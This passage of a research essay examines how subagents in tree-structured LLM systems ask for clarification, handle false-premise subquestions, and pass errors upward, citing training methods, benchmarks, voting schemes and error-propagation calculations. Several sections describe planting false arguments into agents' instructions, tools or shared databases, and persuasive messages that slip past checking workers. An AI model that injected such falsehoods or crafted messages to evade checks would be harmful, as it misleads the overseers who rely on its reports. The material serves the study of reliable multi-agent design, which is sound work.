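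Outsiders can't tell from these figures how often Claude failed to ask when it should have. People gave missing technical context as a reason for 32% of their interruptions, so Claude evidently missed some chances to ask. The sessions had a person at the keyboard, so the figures are weak evidence of how a subagent handles a vague request from its parent.

### Rewarding useful questions

Prompting a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't reliably teach it when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, instructions that let it either ask or answer. On questions about financial tables, it asked in 33% of the ambiguous cases and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than asking at random.

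Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for asking useful questions and for asking them at the right time. Suppose a table lists a company's tax losses for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for "the amount" without naming a year. Training proceeds like this:

1. The model first studies about 1,300 example conversations.
2. It then makes five attempts at each question. In each attempt it can ask up to three clarifying questions, and another model, GPT-4o, plays a user who knows which year is meant.
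3. The program scores the final answer by how many words it shares with the correct one.
4. For each clarifying question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y$ with and without the user's reply. The information gain is the difference between the logarithms:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P(y \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(y \mid \text{without the reply})$$

5. At the end, the program adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the question as ambiguous.
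6. It adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely.

If "Which year do you mean?" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39, which the program multiplies by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.42. "Could you provide more context?" might get the user to repeat the question, which raises the probability to 0.21 and gives a reward of about 0.015.

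The final bonus works as follows:

| | The model asked | The model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Compared with staying silent, asking raises the bonus by 0.6 on an ambiguous question and lowers it by 0.3 on a clear one. If a question has a chance $p$ of being ambiguous, a model trying to maximize the bonus alone should ask when $0.6p > 0.3(1-p)$, or $p > 1/3$. A worker trained this way should stay willing to flag problems. The real threshold may differ, because the answer's score also counts and the program rescales rewards within each group of attempts.

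After training, the model scored 0.795 out of 1 on the financial questions, up from 0.581 after the first step alone, when it never asked for clarification. It asked in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones, but only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. In a set of 1,000 questions, it would therefore request clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be unnecessary.

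Li and colleagues then removed each reward in turn. Without the bonus, the model asked in only 17% of ambiguous cases. Without the information reward, it still asked in 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the model itself judged the questions instead of the frozen copy, it asked in 23% of ambiguous cases and its overall score fell to 0.607. One likely reason is that the standard shifted as the model learned.

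The method depends on a cooperative user and on a dataset that labels which questions are ambiguous. The researchers tried it only on models of up to nine billion parameters, with one training run per result. The labels mark ambiguity, so training on them could teach a child to ask about "cheaper" but would give it no reason to question "adults."

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that if the simulated user in such training reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the model learns to ask vague questions. Their simulated user gives details only when the question is specific. They trained a small separate model to read an agent's work after each action and ask a question if something seemed to be missing. Average success on customer-service tasks rose from 15.4% to 17.8%, a gain of only one or two tasks in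 each test set. Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, while the trained version asked 1.3.

### Asking when the request itself is uncertain

Training isn't possible for developers who only rent a model from another company. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses only instructions. He starts from a weakness in asking an agent for a single confidence score. An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and it should ask the user only in the latter case. His agent therefore reports two numbers at every step:

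1. It rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one reasonable meaning) through 0.5 (the user probably has a preference that isn't stated) to 1 (critical details are missing).
2. It chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help.
3. If the first number is 0.5 or more, it has to ask for clarification instead of acting.

He tested this with five models on an online shop and a text-based household game, after making half of the requests incomplete. For example, he might remove the desk from "Put a clean mug on the desk." He measured the results with F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it caught. On the household game, the average F1 was 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence score.

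However, an agent can get a fairly high F1 by asking often. If half the requests are incomplete, an agent that questions every request catches all of them and is right half the time, for an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 in the household game and 0.46 in the shop, but individual models varied widely. In the game, GPT-5.1 was right in 94% of the cases where it asked, but it caught only 48% of the incomplete requests. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, it caught 4%. In the shop it caught about 11%, while GLM-4.7 caught 83%.

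The extra reporting may also distract from the work. Across all the tests, average success was 28.6% with a single score that the agent then forgot, 27.8% when it kept the score in its notes, and 27.0% with Matsnev's two scores. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference that small could be chance. But in runs where only the two-score method failed, Matsnev often saw the agent spend much of its reasoning on whether the goal was complete and little on its action. In a tree, a separate checker could avoid this.

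### Asking a parent instead of a user

In nearly all these experiments, whoever answers the clarifying question knows what the request was supposed to mean. A parent agent may not know, and the child agent may have no way to ask.

Very little research directly tests whether agents ask each other for clarification. *AgentAsk* (2025), one of the few papers on the subject, describes a module that checks messages as one agent hands work to another, looks for four types of error, and resolves them by asking questions. Because the module is added to the system, its results can't show how often agents would ask each other questions without it.

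Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley developed a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that includes "fail to ask for clarification." *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a rate of 6.8% for this failure, compared with 15.7% for repeating steps, 13.2% for actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, and 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input. These are probably shares of all recorded failures, not of all runs, because the rates in each group of failures add up to the group's total. The paper presents the figures as results from its own agents, but they appear to match those Cemri and colleagues published for theirs, so they may not be independent evidence.

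The true share could be quite different, because a missing question is harder to spot in a transcript than a repeated step. The reader has to know that the request was unclear. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that language models are unreliable at assigning detailed error labels to whole transcripts, especially when they must trace a mistake to a particular turn.

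Most practical work tries to make questions unnecessary. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, requires its main agents to make every prompt to a subagent self-contained. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that a prompt should specify when to stop and report uncertainty, and tells users never to delegate "fix everything." In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents turned physics into proofs that a computer can check, the main agent could give a subagent a list of statements already known to be false, so that it would not try to prove them.

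*ScopeAct* (2026) gives the child agent a limited way to object. The parent splits a phone task into subgoals, each with a condition such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed." The child chooses what to tap and can signal an interruption that hands control back to the parent. As with the "?" in the 2018 amplification experiments, the parent learns that it needs to step in.

Better prompts and subagents more willing to ask questions still wouldn't catch every mistake. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that main agents often add information when they write a request for a subagent, and that they add more than a single agent adds to its own searches. In one case, a user asked when a 2026 book called *The Night We Met*, by Abby Jimenez, came out. GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. The request was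 clear, so even a subagent that questioned every ambiguous request would have answered it. If GPT-5 had also passed on the user's words, the subagent could have seen that the question was about a book.

Researchers could adapt Pu and colleagues' method to test parent and child models together. They would leave the full task in the parent's workspace, delete a detail from its message to the child, and give the child a label such as "needs information." They would then measure how often the child used the label, how often the parent responded, and whether the parent's answer came from the workspace or was a guess. If the child asked half the time, the parent responded to half of those questions, and 80% of its answers were correct, only 20% of the missing details would reach the child. A test with a simulated user who always knows the answer measures only how often the child asks.

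## False-premise subquestions and how their answers travel up the tree

A child agent may correctly guess a missing detail, but no guess can correctly answer a question that rests on a false premise. If a hospital committee asks how the placebo group fared in a trial that had none, any figure the child returns will be wrong, and the parent may build on it before anyone checks.

### Direct and corrective answers

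The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the definition of presupposition from Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's 1976 work on the logic of questions. A question presupposes a statement if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting happened. Its direct answers are that there was a quorum and that there wasn't. The reply "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer because it denies the presupposition.

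Most theorists don't count a corrective answer as an answer to the question. This matters when designing a form for replies. If the form's only box is for the share of placebo patients who recovered, a worker can't use it to report that the trial had no placebo group.

Designers of database systems met the problem in the 1970s, when they began letting people ask questions in ordinary English. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, a 1978 paper from the University of Pennsylvania, gives a hypothetical exchange in which a user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The system returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and it answers no. The user asks how many people passed, and it answers zero. The system reveals that the university didn't offer CIS500 that spring only when the user asks whether it did. Every reply was true, but a user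 who stopped after two questions would have thought that the whole class had passed.

Kaplan explains this with a convention of polite conversation under which people ask a question only if they think more than one direct answer is possible. Someone who asks what day John goes to his weekly piano lesson must believe he has one. Someone who asks whether Sandy passed an exam must believe Sandy took it, or they would already know the answer was no.

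If John has no lessons, naming any day of the week is a false answer, whereas "no" is still a true answer if Sandy never took the exam. Kaplan calls a belief a presumption of a question if it follows from all the direct answers except one. The question about failing students presumes that the course took place, because every direct answer except "none" implies it.

A failed presumption is the more dangerous of the two in a tree of subcalls, because the child's answer will pass a check. Suppose a parent asks who failed CIS500, gets "none," and tells its own parent that no student failed. The grandparent may then recommend the course's teaching methods to other departments. The child's answer will match the database even if the course was never offered. A lecture slide in UT Austin's *Problems with NL Interfaces* lists three possible readings of zero students failing a course one summer: nobody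 failed, the university didn't offer the course that summer, or the course doesn't exist.

### A program that checked the user's assumptions

Kaplan built a query system called CO-OP that gave corrective answers. For a question such as "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", it worked like this:

1. It turned the question into four linked sets: students, Fs, linguistics and courses.
2. It searched the database for students who fitted the whole description.
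3. If it found any, it listed them.
4. If it found none, it tried the smaller questions contained in the original, such as whether the database had any linguistics courses. This question contains nine.
5. If one of those also came back empty, it reported that instead: "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

The method used only the question's wording and an ordinary database. It didn't need general knowledge of universities or the user's reason for wanting the list, so Kaplan could expect it to work on a new database without changes. He emphasized this portability in the title of a later journal article, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982). For the same reason, false premises are easier for a stateless child to handle than misguided questions. The wording of a question contains its presuppositions, but its purpose may be recorded only in the parent's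 workspace.

CO-OP looked for a false assumption only when a search found nothing, though. A language model that reads a trial report will often find something to put under the placebo heading, such as the figures for the patients on drug A, and then a rule triggered by an empty result doesn't apply. CO-OP could also treat a missing record as good evidence that the thing didn't exist, which a child that sees only one page of a report can't do.

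### How often models correct a false premise

Research on language models returned to the subject around 2022. The CREPE dataset contains questions that people asked in an online forum, about a quarter of which have a false presupposition. Models of the time were moderately good at identifying a question's assumptions but struggled to tell whether they were true. Models also had trouble with *Question Answering with Questionable Assumptions*, a dataset of real search queries from the same year by Najoung Kim and colleagues. One example is "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?", which has no correct date because she didn't discover it.

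AbstentionBench followed in 2025 and included false premises among several reasons for a model to abstain. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training a model to reason made it worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Reasoning training may not always have this effect, since a 2026 paper reports that rewarding models for efficient reasoning improves abstention, at least on underspecified tasks.

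These tests are a poor guide to how often a child in the tree would flag a false premise. Models have improved a lot since 2025, and an average over several kinds of faulty question may hide large differences between the kinds. The tests also mostly used general-knowledge questions. A model may remember who discovered uranium, but it would have to read a trial's report to learn whether the trial had a placebo group. It is therefore safer to treat the child's flagging rate as a variable and see how much the results depend on it.

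### The chance that an error reaches the top

Suppose a tree makes $n$ leaf calls, the calls at the bottom that send out no subquestions of their own. A share $p$ of them are ill-posed. A child flags an ill-posed request with probability $f$, and somebody then fixes it. If the child doesn't flag it, its bad answer passes through $k$ levels of workers, each of which catches it with probability $s$. A given leaf call therefore sends an error all the way up with probability $p(1-f)(1-s)^k$, and the chance that at least one of the $n$ calls does so is

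$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-f)(1-s)^k\bigr)^n$$

Suppose every worker asks four subquestions and the tree has three levels above the leaves, which gives 64 leaf calls. Suppose also that 5% of those calls are ill-posed, or about three in a typical run, and that each level catches 30% of the errors that reach it. If children flag half of the ill-posed requests, the chance that at least one error reaches the final answer is 42%. If they flag 90%, the chance falls to 10%.

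Each of the three levels would have to catch 59% of errors instead of 30% to get the same improvement without better flagging. That is probably harder, because the child has the trial report in front of it, while the workers above see only a sentence giving the number of placebo patients who recovered.

A fourth level would add another check but would also quadruple the number of leaf calls, so the expected number of errors that get through would rise by a factor of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. With 256 leaf calls, the chance that at least one error gets through is 79% if children flag half of the bad requests and 26% if they flag 90%. The expected number of errors would grow with depth unless each level caught at least three in four.

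The formula also assumes that every flag leads to a repair. If parents ignore half of the flags, and an ignored flag is no better than none, a child that flags 90% of bad requests effectively flags only 45%. The chance of an error in the 64-leaf tree then goes back up to about 45%. But an error that reaches the root doesn't always make the final answer wrong, since the root may not need that figure.

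### When copies share blind spots

The formula assumes that each worker has an independent chance to catch the error, which is doubtful when all the workers are copies of one model. If a child misses a false premise because of a mistake all the copies make, its parent will probably miss it too.

The parent of the child that made the error is especially badly placed to catch it, because the parent wrote the question. It already believes that the trial had a placebo group, so it expects to see a placebo figure. The table shows what happens in the 64-leaf tree if this parent never catches the error, and in the worst case, where no node above the child ever catches an error the child missed.

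| Who can catch an error the child missed | Children flag 50% | Children flag 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three levels, independently | 42% | 10% |
| Only the two levels above the parent | 55% | 15% |
| Nobody | 80% | 27% |

The worst case is too pessimistic for some errors, because workers higher up may have information that the child lacked. For example, a grandparent that had sent a different child to summarize the trial's design could check the answer against that summary. Copies with the same abilities can still catch one another's mistakes if they read different things.

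Errors in different leaves can also be linked. If the parent believes the placebo group exists, it may mention it in all four of its subquestions. Suppose that bad requests always come in fours, and that the four children and everyone above them either notice all four or miss them all. The tree then has 16 independent groups, and with children flagging half the time, the chance that any error gets through falls from 42% to 13%. The average number of errors stays the same, because each group that gets through brings four wrong answers. These answers would also agree with one another, and the parent would probably take that as confirmation.

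### Planting a falsehood in an agent system

Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how false statements affect a multi-agent system. They wrote 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments. A planning agent divided up each task, several agents worked on it over a few rounds of messages, and a final agent wrote the result. When the researchers put the false arguments into one agent's instructions, one of its tools, or a database that all the agents used, the success rate fell from 87% to 68%.

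The system still succeeded about three-quarters as often as before, either because some agent rejected the falsehood or because it didn't matter. Adding an agent that monitored the most important message channels and argued against suspected falsehoods raised success by about 10 points, recovering roughly half of the loss.

The experiment's falsehoods were harder to resist than a bad subquestion in one way and easier in others. An attacker who supplies several arguments for a falsehood applies more pressure than a parent that mentions a placebo group in passing. But the falsehoods contradicted things that language models already know, so any agent had a chance of recognizing them, whereas a model can't work out from its training how one hospital trial was set up. An agent may also resist an offhand premise less than an argument, because nobody is trying to persuade it.

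### Mentioning an error and making one

Whether errors spread from agent to agent depends on what the researcher counts as an error. In the preprint *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdraws his earlier claim that agents pick up false beliefs by reading one another's messages.

In the experiment, three agents planned a trip. One wrote the itinerary, one handled bookings, and one advised on things like weather. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In some runs the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each saw everything the other two wrote. A language model then judged the agents' outputs against six facts about the trip, with instructions to count any statement incompatible with a fact. By that measure, sharing messages raised the hallucination rate from 0.289 to 0.554.

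But an agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has mentioned the wrong city without believing in it. Rodrigues had three models from different companies go through 1,832 saved outputs and label each fact according to whether the output asserted a wrong value itself or attributed it to somebody else. The rate at which outputs mention wrong values is the sum of those two rates, so the effect of sharing messages splits the same way:

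| Effect of sharing all messages | Change in rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong values that agents reported as someone else's | +0.2204 |
| Wrong values that agents asserted themselves | −0.0208 |
| All mentions of wrong values | +0.1996 |

The change in asserted errors wasn't distinguishable from zero. Of the 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, and one gave the right destination. The apparent contagion was mostly agents reporting a colleague's mistake.

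Agents elsewhere may not do as well, because these agents were prompted to point out discrepancies explicitly and had the correct destination in their own instructions. With a different model, 2 of 40 outputs asserted the wrong city, and in later trials the rate of such assertions went down or slightly up depending on how many judges had to agree. The study covers one set of agents and 13 handwritten scenarios, and no human has yet checked the judges' labels.

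The scoring mistake matters even if errors do turn out to spread elsewhere. A judge that counts any mention of a nonexistent placebo group as a hallucination could mark down a child for replying "You asked about the placebo group, but the trial had none." If developers used such a judge to choose which replies to reward, they would train children to stop correcting false premises.

### Tracing a failure back to the question

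When a run fails, someone has to work out whether the child's answer or the parent's question was at fault. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, give an example in which the main agent notes at step 14 that a place has to be within a five-minute walk, the web-search agent overlooks this at step 16, and the failure shows up at step 19. It isn't obvious whether the main agent should have stressed the limit more or the search agent should have read more carefully.

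The usual rule in this research is to blame a failed run on the earliest step whose correction would have made it succeed. In the placebo case, that step is the parent's question. Correcting the child's answer would also have saved the run, but that answer comes later, so it isn't blamed. This works for someone who wants to repair the question, but a designer who wants to know how often children miss a chance to object would also have to count those later steps.

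Wang and colleagues' program splits a log into subtasks, describes what a good result for each would have been, and works backward from the failure. At each faulty step, it checks whether something earlier caused the fault. On logs from hand-designed systems, it identified the right agent 78% of the time but the right step only 29% of the time. On logs from automatically generated systems, the figures were 77% and 52%. Finding which message introduced an error is therefore difficult even with the whole log.

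A run can also contain several errors, some of which cause others. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, collected annotated runs and looked for kinds of error that tend to follow one another. To test whether an early error caused a later one, they had a model rewrite the faulty step and let the agents continue from there. If the later error disappeared, they kept the link. They then gave the resulting map of links to a model that looked for errors in runs. On one set of runs, this raised the F1 of the open model GPT-oss-120B from 26 to 37 out of 100. Its score for getting both the kind of error and its location right rose only from 4.6 to 9.5. The researchers built the map from all the annotated runs, including those they tested it on, which may have inflated the result somewhat.

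During these reruns, the researchers kept every tool's output from the original run. That isolates the effect on the agents' reasoning, but it would understate the harm done by a bad subquestion. For example, if the faulty step is a search for placebo results and a repair changes it to ask about the patients on A, the agents will still get the old search results, and the later errors will probably remain.

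### Why voting repairs slips but not questions

The obvious way to protect a tree from errors is to ask several copies the same thing and compare their answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this can go. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would be expected to make its first mistake after about a hundred.

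MAKER gives each move to a separate call, which sees only what it needs for that move. It keeps making calls until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other (this $k$ is a margin of votes and has nothing to do with levels of the tree). If each call is right with probability $v$, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-v}{v}\right)^k}$$

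If each call is right 90% of the time, accepting a move once it leads by three votes makes it correct 99.86% of the time, which still means over a thousand mistakes in a million moves. With a lead of eight, the chance of a mistake falls to about one in 43 million per move, and the whole puzzle comes out right about 98% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

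The method works because the right answer is the most common one, as the researchers say themselves. They also assume that somebody has already divided the task into sensible steps. Suppose that 70% of copies would answer the placebo request by reporting the patients on A, and 30% would say that there was no placebo group. With $v = 0.3$, the same formula gives the corrective answer a 7% chance of winning when the winner needs a lead of three votes and a 0.1% chance when it needs a lead of eight, so voting makes a common mistake nearly certain.

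If 60% of the copies noticed the false premise, the corrective answer would win 77% of the time when a three-vote lead is required and 96% of the time when an eight-vote lead is required. Voting favors the answer that copies give most often, whether or not that answer is right.

MAKER's method of counting votes would need changing in a tree where children can object. In the experiments, votes counted together only if they matched exactly. That works for a move in a puzzle, but "The trial had no placebo group" and "Nobody took a placebo" would count as different answers, while the copies that accepted the false premise would all return the same number. Labeled replies would fix this, because every child that chose "premise false" would cast the same vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

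The program also uses red-flagging, which means it discards any reply with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, and makes the call again, since a model that gets the format wrong may well have reasoned badly too. If a child's objection didn't fit the expected format, the program would discard it and keep calling until some copy supplied a number. Even if 60% of copies objected, all the counted votes would come from the other 40%.

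### Missing answers and wrong answers

An objection that leaves the parent without a figure may do less harm than a wrong figure. Engineers who design codes for noisy channels have long known that a missing symbol, which they call an erasure, does less harm than a wrong one. Suppose a sender transmits the same bit three times. If two copies are lost and the receiver can detect that they're missing, the third still gives the message, but if noise flips two copies, a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

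Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, apply this theory to groups of agents. In one of their examples, agents check a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step wrongly turns 2k + 2j into 2(k + j + 1). If the agent responsible for that step abstains, the others may still find the error. For example, if a test of steps 1 to 3 together fails, and steps 1 and 2 are known to be correct, the error must be in step 3. The paper works out when a large network will fill in all its gaps this way and when some will remain. Abstentions, tests that return no verdict and lost messages affect the result differently, so fixing one doesn't make up for the others.

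This is a reason to prefer a child that returns "?" to one that returns a number it should doubt, and a child that says what is wrong is even more useful. But the theory assumes that every answer an agent does give is correct, so it doesn't cover confident wrong answers or failures that several agents share. A false premise that all the copies accept produces both.

### Persuasive errors

John Wentworth thinks some errors are better than other answers at getting past the workers above. He imagines a worker deep in an HCH tree who ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument is gripping enough, the next worker passes it on whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, many such messages will arise, and people at each level will choose which ones to send further. The message that reaches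 the top may be the one, out of an enormous number, that people are most likely to pass on. This can happen even if everyone in the tree is honest and trying to help.

An error like this has $s = 0$ in the formula, so extra levels of checking don't make it less likely to reach the top. If one leaf reply in a thousand contains such an error, a tree with 64 leaf calls has about a 6% chance of passing at least one to the top. With 10,000 leaf calls, it almost certainly will.

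Wei Dai, who had stressed that copies share one goal, asked for a theory or a model of HCH itself to support Wentworth's comparison with companies. Another commenter thought the real weakness was that HCH rarely tests its beliefs against the world. If workers had a laboratory where they could run experiments on many of the subquestions, they would often catch persuasive falsehoods. The commenter also asked whether Wentworth would expect catchy errors to cripple any large civilization. If not, Wentworth would have to explain what protects civilizations but not HCH.

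A third commenter suggested spending 90% or even 99% of the tree's work on incentives, surveillance and training people to reason well, which would be too much overhead for most human projects. Wentworth replied that HCH would have to do all of that work itself, and that the work looked about as hard as the alignment problem HCH is supposed to solve.

The reply about experiments seems the strongest of these, and it limits the worry to questions that nobody can check. Anyone who looks at the trial data can refute an eloquent but false argument that drug B is harmless to children, but there is no similar check on whether a plan for the next fifty years is wise. Wentworth hasn't shown how often irresistible errors occur, and his conclusion depends on that rate and on the size of the tree.

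Voting offers some protection here too, because it counts how many copies give an answer, regardless of how well they argue for it. A message that one copy in a thousand would write has almost no chance of winning. But the copies have to answer separately, since one that reads the argument before voting may be persuaded. Voting also multiplies the number of calls, because the parent has to send the same question to several children.

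A parent filling in a table may prefer a wrong answer to a flag even when the answer isn't eloquent, because "60 in 100 recovered" fits the cell, while "there was no placebo group" means more work. Suppose the parent in the 64-leaf tree sends each request to three children, each of which independently flags an ill-posed request 90% of the time. If the parent uses a number whenever any child supplies one, it will accept a number in 27% of the ill-posed cases, and the chance that an error reaches the top rises from 10% to 26%. If it instead stops whenever any child raises a flag, an error gets through only when all three miss the problem, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. Shared blind spots would make the real improvement much smaller, and the parent would stop more often for mistaken flags.
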